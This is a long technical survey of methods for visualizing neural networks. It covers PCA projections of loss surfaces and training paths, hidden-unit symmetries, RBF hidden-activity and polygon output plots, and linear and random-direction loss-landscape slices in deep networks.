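Kordos and Duch also used the eigenvalues to explain why training can be difficult. They reported that training slowed as the first eigenvalue outgrew the second, and could easily fail when the ratio exceeded 100. They argued that the algorithm had to find the direction of a narrow ravine very precisely. However, the eigenvalues describe the path, and an easy run that goes almost straight to a solution also has a very large ratio, since the second eigenvalue is zero when the path is perfectly straight.

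They also concluded that local minima are rare in ordinary MLPs whose activation functions always rise. A local minimum is a point from which every small move raises the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere. However, a plane through 35 dimensions will miss most such points, and the plane of a successful run is even less likely to contain one, because that run did not get stuck. The plot can also show a dip that is not a local minimum, because the loss may still fall along one of the other 33 dimensions.

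Other methods have also been slow to settle whether local minima exist, even for XOR, the problem of recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. Bosman recounts that Hamey found no local minima in the XOR error surface, and that a year later Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues identified its stationary points (where the gradient is zero) as saddle points, from which the error can still decrease. More recently, Mehta and colleagues found local minima, and their number grew with the size of the hidden layer.

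### Does the picture depend on the path?

Kordos and Duch trained the same networks repeatedly, with different algorithms and random starting weights. The surface sometimes rotated, or parts of it moved slightly up or down, but its overall structure stayed the same. Backpropagation gave less uniform results than the other methods. They concluded that the dataset and the network, rather than the training method and starting point, determine the character of the surface.

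They compared the plots by eye. Bosman criticizes their longer survey for relying on the same method. The survey gives no numerical comparison and uses vague terms such as "more complex".

Kordos and Duch's failed runs are a better test of how the plot depends on the training path. When training failed, the plotted surface was too flat and too high. A failed run and a successful run on the same problem have the same network, data and loss function, and therefore the same loss surface. They differ only in the path, which determines the plane used for the plot. Kordos and Duch accordingly limited their claim to methods that converge to optimal solutions.

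Even successful runs can produce different pictures. Suppose a network has three weights and its loss is L = x² + 2z² + (y² − 1)². If gradient descent starts at (3, 1, 2), the slope for y is zero, so y stays at 1 and the path curves down to (0, 1, 0). PCA finds the plane y = 1, where the loss is x² + 2z², a single oval bowl. If training starts at (3, 0.1, 0), z stays at 0 and the path ends at the same solution. PCA now finds the plane z = 0, where the loss is x² + (y² − 1)², which has two valleys with a saddle point between them. Someone who saw only the first plot would not know that there was a second solution.

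This example doesn't show how often real networks behave this way, and Kordos and Duch's repeated runs suggest that small ones often don't. But some of the agreement would appear with almost any plane. If we multiply all the weights by a growing factor, the sigmoids approach 0 or 1 and the loss levels off. The level depends on the direction and can change abruptly between nearby directions. A plane through the origin therefore tends to have plateaus, ridges and ravines that extend outward, whatever path produced it.

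The plots also extend well beyond the region where training usually takes place. The iris plots cover distances from −100 to 100 along PC1. Bosman trained a network of the same size 30 times with backpropagation, and after 1,000 iterations all the weights lay between −15 and 15. Even if all 35 weights had reached 15, the network's distance from the origin would have been only 89.

Plotting the loss on the plane of PC1 and PC2 still has an advantage over plotting it against two individual weights. Kordos and Duch call their principal component view "incomparably better". *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) plots the loss against pairs of weights for an XOR network with nine weights. Each plot varies two weights and fixes the other seven, and there are 36 possible pairs. The iris network has 595 pairs, and each plot would leave 33 weights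 fixed.

In large networks these two-weight plots can be almost flat, because many weights must change together to affect the loss. A principal component changes all the weights at once, in proportions that occurred during training. This is a good reason to prefer directions that combine many weights, but random directions also combine them. Kordos and Duch compared their plots only with planes of two individual weights, which does not show that the directions have to come from PCA.

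### The 384 copies of a small network

Swapping the hidden units of the example network moves it a distance of 6.8 through weight space without changing its output. A sign flip also moves the network without changing its output. It is simplest with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that runs from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the sign of every weight into a tanh unit, including its bias, reverses the sign of the unit's activity. Reversing the signs of the weights out of the unit cancels this change.

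The ordinary sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so flipping the signs of a hidden unit's weights also requires a change to the bias in the next layer. The first hidden unit of the example network has weights 2 and −1, bias −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. After the flip, these become −2, 1, 1 and −1, and the output bias rises from 0 to 1. For the input (1, 0), the output unit receives 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 before the flip and 1 − 0.269 − 0.269 = 0.462 after it, even though the flip moves the network 5.4 units through weight space.

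A layer of h hidden units can be numbered in h! ways, and each unit can be flipped or not, so there are 2^h·h! equivalent networks. That makes 8 for the example network, 384 for the iris network with four hidden units, and about 10^188 for the iris network with 100.

These symmetries do not affect a plot of a single run, because each unit keeps its number throughout training. When several runs share a plot, however, two may end far apart even though their networks compute the same function, and PC1 may reflect only how the units are numbered. The space between the dots can also be misleading. Halfway between the example network and its swapped copy, both outgoing weights are 0, so the output is 0.5 for every input.

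Eilertsen and colleagues ran into this problem in a collection of 16,000 trained image-recognition networks. They warn that two networks trained with the same settings may be farther apart in weight space than two trained with different settings. They trained other networks to predict the settings from the weights instead of relying on distances.

Symmetry can also explain why separate runs give similar loss surfaces. If a second run follows the same path as the first but with its hidden units in a different order, PCA gives the same components with their entries reordered. The plotted loss surfaces are then identical, even though the two planes may lie in very different parts of weight space. This may be part of the reason Kordos and Duch's repeated runs looked alike.

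In *Ultrametric Structure in Autoencoder Error Surfaces* (1998), Gallagher, Downs and Wood removed the symmetries before comparing runs. They studied encoder networks, which must reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer that is usually smaller. The networks had four or eight inputs, the same number of outputs, and from one hidden unit up to the number of inputs. For each size, they collected the final weights of 1,000 backpropagation runs of 30,000 epochs each. They then replaced each network with an equivalent one in a single region of weight space that contains one copy of every network.

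They called the end points "apparent minima" because a run may stop on a wide flat area instead of at a true minimum. In many of the networks, most runs ended at one of a few loss values. Networks with more hidden units reached a loss near zero more often.

Gallagher and colleagues also ran PCA on the end points, so each dot was a finished network from a different run. For the network with four inputs, one hidden unit and four outputs, which has 13 weights, three components captured 83% of the variance. The plot helped to show that, for any three end points, the two longest sides of the triangle between them tend to be nearly equal. This is typical of points that form clusters within clusters, like species on an evolutionary tree. The rank correlation between the two longest sides was 0.93 for this network. It was low for the random starting weights and rose quickly during training, so the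 number of dimensions alone can't explain the high correlation.

Restricting the weights to one region removes exact copies, but it can also separate networks that are nearly the same. One possible rule for tanh units is to reverse the signs of the bias and all the weights of any unit whose bias is negative, then sort the units by bias. This rule leaves a unit with a bias of 0.01 unchanged but reverses an almost identical unit with a bias of −0.01. Later methods avoid this by matching the units of two networks before comparing them.

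## Hidden activity and outputs of radial basis function networks, 2003–2004

Włodzisław Duch, who drew loss surfaces with Kordos, also plotted networks' outputs and hidden activity. Because these plots don't show weights, they avoid most of the trouble with renumbered hidden units. Each dot is one input, and the weights stay fixed.

Duch plotted both multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and radial basis function (RBF) networks. He and P. Korzybski described RBF networks as "rather simple" in the notes of *Topographically Correct Visualization*, a project that began in 1997, but they were still unsure which points would be useful for drawing an MLP.

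### Hidden units that measure distance

Each hidden unit of an RBF network stores a centre c, which is a point in the input space, and a width σ. Its activity for an input x is

φ(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖²/σ²),

where ‖x − c‖ is the distance from the input to the centre. The activity is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ. The output is a weighted sum of the H hidden activities plus a bias:

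y(x) = w₀ + w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_H φ_H(x).

The lecture slides *Radial Basis Function Networks* describe training such a network in two stages. The first stage places the centres without using the correct answers. One method is k-means clustering, which starts with k of the data points as centres. It assigns every data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the centres stop moving. A unit's width can then be the average distance from its centre to a few nearby points.

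The second stage finds the output weights. Let Φ be a matrix with one row for each training input, containing its hidden activities and a 1 for the bias, and let d be the list of correct outputs. The weights with the smallest total squared error are

w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀd.

This is a single calculation, so training can be orders of magnitude faster than backpropagation.

The hidden layer is easy to draw because its axes have a meaning from the start. An activity of 0.9 in an RBF unit means that the input is about 0.32σ from the centre, whereas in a sigmoid unit it means only that the input lies somewhere along one side of a boundary. The RBF activity doesn't show direction, though, and inputs far from every centre all land near the origin of hidden space, however far apart they are.

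### XOR with two centres

In *Analysis of decision boundaries of radial basis function neural networks*, Jung and Lee (2000) described how the hidden units of an RBF classifier move the data into a new space, where the output units draw a straight boundary. XOR is the smallest problem that needs both steps, because no straight line in the input plane separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

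With one centre at (0, 0), the other at (1, 1) and the same width σ for both, a hidden unit's activity is q = exp(−1/σ²) at a distance of 1 from its centre. At the opposite corner, √2 away, it is q². In hidden space, (0, 0) maps to (1, q²) and (1, 1) maps to (q², 1). The other two inputs are at a distance of 1 from both centres, so they appear as the same dot at (q, q).

A straight line can now separate the classes. The two activities add up to 1 + q² for one class and 2q for the other, which leaves a gap of

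1 + q² − 2q = (1 − q)².

The gap is 0.40 at σ = 1, the width used in the slides' plot of this example, and only 0.011 at σ = 3. It is never zero, so the output unit can solve XOR at any width. But to make the outputs of the two classes differ by 1, both outgoing weights must equal 1 divided by the gap, which is 2.5 at σ = 1 and 90 at σ = 3.

Narrow units make the gap larger, almost 1 at σ = 0.3, but that doesn't make them better. The table below shows what happens to two altered copies of the input (0, 0) when the boundary lies halfway between the classes. A copy stays in the correct class if its sum is above the halfway value.

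| Width σ | Gap | Halfway value | Sum for (0.3, 0.3) | Sum for (−0.1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.795 | 1.877 | 1.762 |

Only σ = 1 handles both copies correctly. At σ = 0.3, the point (0.3, 0.3) is too far from the centre to produce much activity. At σ = 3, the classes are so close together that moving each coordinate by 0.1 crosses the boundary.

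A plot of the four original inputs would show the second problem, because the dots crowd together, but not the first, because σ = 0.3 gives the cleanest plot. Choosing a width from the plot therefore requires including some inputs that the network did not train on.

### Two ways to fail at XOR

The centres matter as much as the width. K-means doesn't use the classes, and with two centres the tightest clusters are pairs of neighbouring corners. The centres might end up at (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). Each centre is then equally far from (0, 0) and (0, 1), so these two inputs land on the same dot and no output layer can separate them, although they belong to different classes.

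Duch (2007) described a different failure in *Learning data structures with inherent complex logic*. He replaced each corner of the square with a small cloud of points and placed two Gaussian units by maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the data most probable. The first unit's centre settled in a corner cloud and the second's near the middle of the square. The second unit hardly distinguishes between the clouds because the middle is equally far from all four corners. The first unit's activity is high for its own cloud, lower for the two neighbouring clouds and lowest for the opposite one.

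The hidden space therefore contained three clean clusters, but one class lay on both sides of the other. The network was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. When Duch replaced the usual threshold with a rule that checked whether an input fell in the middle interval, cross-validation accuracy rose to 100%. He concluded that the network "knows, but is not able to tell".

A plot of hidden space distinguishes these two failures immediately, but accuracy does not, because it only records whether each output is right or wrong. A sorted list of raw outputs would also distinguish them here, since the outputs of Duch's network fall into three intervals, while the k-means network gives identical outputs for inputs from different classes.

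The original inputs already formed four tight clouds, each belonging to one class. The hidden layer preserved this information and merged two clouds of the same class, so it did not discover the classes. In *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018), Duch reports that classifying each point by its nearest neighbour in hidden space gives 100% accuracy, but the same method should work just as well on the inputs.

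### Outputs on a polygon

A classification network usually has one output for each class. With two classes, the outputs can serve as the axes of an ordinary plot. Duch's *Coloring black boxes* (2003) introduced a plot for more than two classes, based on an idea from his colleague Norbert Jankowski.

Each class gets one corner of a regular polygon. Let S be the centre of the polygon and rₖ the arrow from S to corner k. An input with outputs o₁, …, o_K goes to the point

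S + o₁r₁ + … + o_K r_K.

The dot lands on a class's corner when the output for that class is 1 and the rest are 0. If every output is 1, the arrows cancel and the dot lands on the centre.

This is the construction that Wejchert and Tesauro used for their trajectory diagrams, with outputs in place of weights, so adding an equal amount to every output does not move the dot. With three classes and outputs between 0 and 1, the dots fill a hexagon around the triangle:

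| Outputs | Position of the dot | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Class 1's corner of the triangle | Class 1 only |
| (a, 0, 0) | On the line from that corner to the centre | A weaker response for class 1 and none for the others |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Midpoint of the side between classes 1 and 2 | Undecided between classes 1 and 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Corner of the hexagon beyond that side | A full response for both classes |
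| (a, a, a) | Centre | The same response for all three classes |

The last row includes both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so an input that resembles nothing the network has learned can appear at the same point as one that produces a full response for every class. Other points are ambiguous too, since (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5) coincide.

If the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, this ambiguity disappears for three classes but remains for four or more. With three classes, the dots stay inside the triangle, and each position corresponds to only one set of outputs. In a pentagon, an even split between classes 1 and 3 is plotted at the same point as a probability of about 0.45 for class 2 and 0.14 for each of the others. A reader could easily mistake one for the other, although class 2 has a probability of zero in the first case and is the most likely class in the second.

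### Twenty runs on 178 wines

Duch tested the plot on 178 wines from one region of Italy, made from three grape varieties (59, 71 and 48 wines). Each wine had 13 measurements, including alcohol content and colour intensity. The problem is easy, since an MLP with two hidden units can separate the varieties perfectly. Duch used three hidden units and trained the network 20 times.

After five iterations, the best run made 27 errors and the worst 107. After ten, the best run made 5 and the worst 71. In the plot of the best run after ten iterations, most wines lay near the correct corners, but four wines of one variety were close to the corner of another. In the worst run, only one variety had separated. Wines of the other two lay near the centre of the triangle and beyond one of its sides, which meant the outputs for both varieties were close to 1.

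A sigmoid is almost flat near 1, so gradient descent corrects outputs there slowly. Duch suggested restarting the run, shrinking the weights, or adding random numbers to them. He also proposed training for a while on only those wines whose two competing outputs were near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steeper. The last idea came from the plot, but he did not report testing it.

Two of the runs reached zero training errors after 30 iterations, and their plots looked similar, with almost all the wines at their corners. But one network did significantly worse on test data. Its errors were on new wines that resembled a few isolated training wines. Duch gives no error rates for this comparison.

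The plots also showed when a network was the wrong size. Two runs with one hidden unit made 6 and 59 errors, and both left two of the three varieties in the middle of the triangle. A network with 30 hidden units, trained on two thirds of the data, made no training errors but placed several test wines near the centre because all its outputs for them were small.

### Noisy copies of the inputs

Duch then added small random numbers to the wines' measurements and plotted the altered data along with the originals, which showed how the network behaved around the training data. For the network with 30 hidden units, 2% noise was enough to produce streaks of dots from the corners to the centre, meaning that a slight change in a wine's measurements could leave all three outputs near zero.

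Weight decay, a form of regularization, reduced this effect. Duch multiplied the weight decay penalty by a constant α and tested the network with 5% noise. Without the penalty, the training wines collapsed onto the three corners, and some of their noisy copies lay on the lines to the centre. With α = 0.05, the copies left the centre. With α = 1 and α = 5, the wines spread around their corners, which Duch considered more realistic because some wines of different varieties are similar. Almost all the copies stayed near the correct corner at α = 5, but he warned that a very large penalty would cause errors.

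Adding noise could also reveal differences between networks with the same number of errors. Two networks each misclassified one training wine, but with 2% noise, one tended to confuse the second and third varieties, while the other tended to confuse the first and second. This difference matters if one kind of mistake is more serious than another.

Duch used stronger noise to compare an MLP with an RBF network. The RBF network had six Gaussian units and made one training error. Its dots were more spread out than the MLP's, and with 2% noise the noisy copies stayed closer to the originals. With 15% noise, an MLP with six hidden units and α = 0.1 made fewer errors than the RBF network, but it placed many copies close to the wrong corners, which means it gave wrong answers with high confidence.

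The two wine networks differ partly because of their units. As an input moves away from every centre, all the RBF activities fall towards zero and the output approaches the bias w₀, whereas a sigmoid unit can stay near 1 however far the input moves. Some of the difference may also come from regularization, which was weak in this MLP. In a five-class problem, Duch found that an MLP with α = 1 behaved predictably even with 100% noise.

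He also applied the method to satellite images of five types of soil, with 36 measurements for each of 3,397 samples. After training an MLP with 30 hidden units, he chose one sample from each class and made 100 noisy copies of it. All the copies of three samples stayed in their clusters, but many copies of the other two moved to the centre or towards a wrong corner, and some landed in the middle of a wrong cluster. One sample is too few to judge a whole class, but it is enough to find places where the network is unreliable.

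The noise test has limits. The noise changes each measurement independently, but the measurements of real wines tend to vary together, so a noisy copy may not resemble any real wine. With enough noise, a copy may also resemble another variety more than its own, and its original label is then no longer a fair standard.

### What a table of the outputs would give

For the wines, a table of outputs has three numbers per sample and the polygon plot has only two, so the plot can't contain anything that the table lacks. The average confidence of the wrong answers would show that the MLP was more confident in its mistakes than the RBF network. Counting noisy copies by their true and assigned variety would show which varieties each of the one-error networks confused. The table is better for finding wines that the network doesn't recognise, because it separates (0, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 1).

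The plot's advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what to count. For example, someone who has seen the streaks from the corners to the centre can measure them by counting the copies whose outputs are all small, but without the plot there would be little reason to choose that statistic.

Much of what Duch learned from the plots came from the noisy copies rather than the polygon. Without noise, the unregularized network's training wines form three points, and the plot shows almost nothing beyond the error count. The noisy copies would also make a table more informative.

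### The cube of hidden activity

In 2004 Duch published two papers on plots of the hidden layer. The first, *Visualization of Hidden Node Activity in Neural Networks*, cites Gallagher and Downs's work on plotting training with PCA. If each hidden unit's activity lies between 0 and 1, every input maps to a point in a cube with one dimension per unit. Each corner of the cube represents one combination of units fully on or off, so H units give 2^H corners.

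Duch introduced a projection onto a lattice of these corners, which can separate corners that a polygon merges. With three units, for example, a dot's height could be the sum of the activities, and its horizontal position could be the third activity minus the first. All eight corners then have different places, with (0, 0, 0) at the bottom and (1, 1, 1) at the top. Other points must still overlap because the picture is two-dimensional. Here, two units that are half on, (0.5, 0, 0.5), appear in the same place as one that is fully on, (0, 1, 0).

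In the second paper, Duch pointed out that an RBF network may reach only some parts of the cube, which he called admissible spaces. In the XOR network, for example, no input can be at both centres, so none can land on the corner (1, 1). The highest activity both units can have at once is exp(−1/(2σ²)), or 0.61 at σ = 1, and it occurs halfway between the centres. The corner (1, 0) can also be out of reach, because when the first unit's activity is 1, the second unit's must be q², which is almost 0 at σ = 0.3 but 0.80 at σ = 3.

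The MLP with nine weights has no such restriction. Its two hidden units combine the inputs in different proportions, so they can produce any pair of activities between 0 and 1. An empty area in a plot of an RBF network may therefore result from the positions and widths of its units rather than a gap in the data.

Duch illustrated the method with RBF networks that solved parity problems, in which the network must decide whether the input has an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is hard for units that respond to nearby inputs. As Grochowski and Duch (2009) explain, changing one bit always changes the answer, so the nearest neighbours of every input belong to the other class.

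Two Gaussian units centred at opposite corners can solve XOR, which is parity with two inputs. With three inputs and centres at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), an input with k ones is mapped to (qᵏ, q³⁻ᵏ), where q is a unit's activation at distance 1 from its centre. The eight inputs form four dots along a curve, and the classes alternate from one dot to the next. A straight line can cross this curve at most twice, but separating the classes would require three crossings. The plot shows that the hidden layer correctly separates the inputs by their number of ones, but the output unit can't compute parity from the result.

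One solution is to add more hidden units. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes a construction with one unit for each possible input pattern, or 1,024 units for ten binary inputs. Connecting small XOR networks in several layers instead takes a number of units roughly proportional to the number of inputs. A plot of the one-unit-per-pattern network could show perfect separation, but that would not be evidence that the network could handle a pattern left out of training.

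Duch instead changed the output rule, after seeing in his plots that both MLPs and RBF networks often formed clean clusters in hidden space while their accuracy was no better than guessing. He proposed *k*-separability as a target for learning. A dataset is *k*-separable if its points, projected onto some line, fall into *k* intervals that each contain only one class. Ordinary linear separation needs two intervals, XOR needs three, and parity with *n* inputs needs *n* + 1.

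This let him count what he had observed in pictures. Of the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs, two are constant, 102 need two intervals, 126 need three and 26 need four. Nearly half the functions therefore cannot be computed with a single threshold but can be computed with a rule that has one middle interval. These counts assume a suitable projection, which a training algorithm still has to find.

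### Hidden layers designed for viewing

Another approach is to plot each hidden unit separately. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues did this for a network that judged logic problems. Its units applied a Gaussian curve to a weighted sum rather than a distance, so they were not RBF units. The researchers plotted each unit's activity for the entire training set in one strip, spreading the dots sideways to reduce overlap. The activities formed distinct bands, which they could relate to features of the problems. Such strips don't require a projection, but they don't show which units are active together.

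Pitoyo Hartono later designed RBF networks whose hidden units form a two-dimensional grid. Training uses the class labels and makes neighbouring units respond to similar inputs, so the hidden layer itself serves as a map. However, the grid constrains what the network learns, and the map may not resemble the hidden layer of an ordinary RBF network trained on the same data.

*RBFNN Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026), an interactive teaching page, shows two interlocked classes becoming separable in the hidden space of an RBF network. The page uses PCA to reduce the hidden activity to two dimensions and shades the background according to a linear classifier fitted to them. With more than two hidden units, PCA may discard the direction that separates the classes, so they can overlap on the screen even when the network's output unit could separate them. This overlap is harder to avoid with large hidden layers.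 For deep networks, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues turned to nonlinear maps in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*.

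## Slices of the loss surface and training paths of deep networks, 2014–2018

Kordos and Duch plotted the loss over a plane that they fitted to a whole training path. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, used a simpler method: they plotted the loss along a straight line through weight space between the first and last checkpoints.

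### The straight-line slice

As a runs from 0 to 1, the points on the line are

θ(a) = (1 − a)·θ_start + a·θ_end,

where θ is the list of all the weights. At each chosen a, one builds the network with those weights and computes its loss on the data.

The smallest example in the paper has two weights. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it should output 1 when the input is 1, so the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². Suppose training starts at (0.1, 0.1) and ends at (1, 1), and let a be the fraction of the way along the straight line between them. At a = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the loss is 0.98, 0.80, 0.49, 0.16 and 0. It falls slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at the solution without rising along the way.

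Goodfellow and colleagues found much the same shape in seven kinds of model, including networks that recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and one that predicted the next word of a text. A finer grid of 200 points showed no hidden bumps. One exception was a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which had a low barrier near the start of the line. Another model had a second dip with a high loss, but its training path had passed far around that dip. The researchers concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

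The training path is not straight, so it may meet obstacles that are not on the line, or go around some that are. In the two-weight network, the loss is zero at (4, 0.25), at (0.25, 4), and all along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that connects them, but it is 12.4 halfway along the straight line between them.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured how far training strayed from the straight line between the initial and final weights by plotting each checkpoint's distance along the line against its distance from it. They made the same plot for random walks, and in high dimensions the walks all traced the same semicircle. The steps before any given moment are nearly perpendicular to the steps after it, so the start, the current point and the end form a nearly right-angled triangle. This places the current point close to a semicircle whose diameter runs from start to end. Because the training paths had a very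 similar shape, the researchers drew no conclusions from the shape and used only the size of the departure from the line. For one network trained on digits, the line accounted for at least two thirds of the length of the weight vector throughout training.

### What the slice cannot show

Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment with larger networks in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*. The MNIST result held. But for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line and fell only towards the end. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 100 evenly spaced points were too few to show any fall before the endpoint.

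Frankle also drew lines to the final weights from later checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, a line starting at iteration 16 of 62,560 already crossed a barrier. For ResNet-50, lines crossed barriers if they started between about iteration 256 and about iteration 50,000 of 112,590. An untrained network has such a high loss that the loss can fall steadily along a line from the initial weights, even through a region that would be a barrier for a line starting at a slightly lower loss.

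The long plateau can be explained by how weights and biases scale along the line, regardless of the path training took. In a ten-layer network without biases, halving every weight multiplies the input's effect on the output by 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001. Halving a bias in the last layer only halves its effect. If the parameters start near zero, the output halfway along the line therefore depends mostly on the biases and hardly on the input. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) proves a result of this kind for a simplified model.

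A network can train without difficulty even when its loss has bumps along a slice. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and spread. With ordinary gradient descent and learning rates up to 0.1, the loss fell steadily along every slice. At a learning rate of 1, 83% of the slices had bumps. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, every slice had bumps at a learning rate of 0.03. All of these networks reached a low training loss.

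Lucas and colleagues also drew slices from 15 unrelated random starting points to the same trained network. These slices looked like the one from the real starting point, so one can infer little from the shape about the route that training took. Part of the reason may be how the network's outputs move along a slice. Lucas and colleagues proved that squared error must fall all the way if the outputs end on their targets and their path turns through less than 90 degrees in total. For the loss to rise, the outputs would have to move away from their targets, and coming back would require a larger turn.

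Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the slice at least predicts accuracy on new images. Their standard network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, had a slice with a plateau and a sudden drop near the end. They then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change | Slice | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | Falls steadily | Higher |
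| Train on fewer images | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Reduce weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Increase weight decay above 0.0005 | Plateau | Lower |

The loss can thus fall steadily along a slice whether accuracy is better or worse. Lucas and colleagues had found that networks whose weights moved farther were more likely to have bumps, but Vlaar and Frankle found exceptions too. At fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001, the loss fell steadily along the slices, but at 0.01 it did not, although the weights should move farthest at 0.1. In another experiment, they started training from the top of a barrier, where the loss was higher than at a random start. The network learned faster and ended up more accurate.

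### Lorch's twelve components

Lorch used the whole path rather than its two ends. The experiments trained two small image-recognition networks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST, and saved the weights every five iterations:

| Dataset | Iterations | Checkpoints | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 145,578 |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 2,000 | 431,080 |

Lorch ran PCA on the checkpoints, kept the first twelve components and plotted all 66 pairs and 220 sets of three for each run. Lorch chose the published plots by hand to highlight visual features, so they don't show how common those features were.

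In every run in which the test loss clearly fell, PC1 rose throughout, while PC2 rose until about halfway and then fell. This pattern held for both datasets and for different optimizers and settings. Lorch did not know what the two components represented.

Other combinations of components traced circles or Lissajous curves, the looping figures that appear when two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. Which components oscillated varied from run to run. Lorch inferred that oscillation accounted for a significant fraction of the variance. However, the number of oscillating components does not show how much of the variance they account for, because later components can have very little variance.

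Lorch's proposed explanation was momentum, a common addition to gradient descent in which each step includes a fraction μ of the previous one. Near a minimum, a single weight w in a valley of curvature k follows

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = μ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − ηk·wₜ,

where η is the learning rate and the bottom of the valley is at 0. This resembles a weight on a spring with friction. Momentum carries w past the bottom, the slope pulls it back, and a steeper valley makes it swing faster. Two directions with different curvatures would therefore oscillate at different frequencies and could draw a Lissajous curve. Lorch cited a 1999 paper by Qian, which had shown that gradient descent with momentum behaves like a set of coupled, damped oscillators near a minimum.

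Momentum changed the shape of the plotted paths, from dense and jagged at low values to smooth arcs at high values. At μ = 0.99, the CIFAR-10 network did not converge in the available time.

But the springs lose their energy too quickly to explain the loops. A swing produced by the equation above shrinks by a factor of √μ at every step. It halves about every 13 steps at μ = 0.9 and every two steps at μ = 0.5, so at the lower value it would mostly fade between one checkpoint and the next. Yet one of Lorch's Lissajous curves came from a CIFAR-10 run with μ = 0.5. Noise in the gradient could start new swings, but they would fade just as fast. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein later proved that a path of pure noise also yields Lissajous curves.

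### Random planes and the size of the weights

Hao Li and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, drew the surroundings of a trained network. They chose two random directions, δ and η, and plotted

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη),

where θ* is the trained network and L is the loss. They wanted to compare how sharp different minima were, meaning how steeply the loss rose around them. Many researchers suspected that networks in flat minima do better on new data.

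Slices along plain random directions do not allow a fair comparison of how sharp two minima are. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and computes v·max(0, wx), where max(0, z), known as ReLU, is the usual activation function in deep networks. The weights w = 1, v = 1 and the weights w = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output for every input. If the input and the target are both 1, each network has a loss of zero. Adding 0.1 to both weights changes the first network's output to 1.21 and the second's to 2.02. The squared errors are then about 0.04 and 1.04, so the second minimum looks far sharper even though the two original networks compute the same function.

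The remedy is filter normalization. A filter is the set of incoming weights of one unit (in an image network, the unit applies the same filter across the whole picture). Li and colleagues rescaled the part of the random direction that belongs to each filter so that it had the same length as the filter itself:

d ← (d/‖d‖)·‖θ‖.

A given distance on the plot now changes every filter by the same proportion. In the example, raising each weight by 10% gives an output of 1.21 in both networks.

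Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images and again with batches of 8,192. Along a straight line between the two solutions, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution sharp. With weight decay, the small-batch solution looked sharp instead, though it still did better on new images. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, so weight decay had shrunk that solution's weights more, which made it look sharper. After filter normalization, the differences were subtler, and the flatter solutions had lower test error.

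The best-known pictures from the paper compare deep networks with and without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A 56-layer network without them had a rugged loss surface with steep walls, while the same network with them had a smooth, bowl-shaped one. At 20 layers, the connections made little visible difference. Li and colleagues also could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, which is some evidence for the contrast beyond the pictures.

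Filter normalization does not always give a readable plot. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) tried several plotting methods on popular image networks and found that the loss often exploded to values that hid the rest of the plot. In networks prone to this problem, filter normalization always triggered it. Measuring the filters' lengths differently or using other axes sometimes helped.

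### Putting the path on the surface

A random plane through a minimum shows the loss around it but almost none of the path that led there. Li and colleagues explain this with the angle between random directions, whose cosine in n dimensions is typically about √(2/(πn)), or 0.002 for Lorch's CIFAR-10 network. A movement of length 100 through weight space would therefore shift the plotted point by only about 0.2 along a random axis. Two such axes capture, on average, 2/n of the squared movement, or 0.0014%. Enlarging the axes to fill the page makes the path look like a jagged scribble. If one axis runs from the start of the path to its end and the other is random, the path looks like a straight line, because the random axis records almost none of its bends.

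Li and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between the checkpoints and the final weights. They computed the loss over a grid on the plane of the first two components and drew the training path over the contours. These two components captured between 40% and 90% of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that the paths are very low-dimensional and suggested that wide, nearly convex regions of the loss surface are the reason. But the first two components of a random walk also capture about three quarters of its variation, so these percentages alone cannot support that conclusion.

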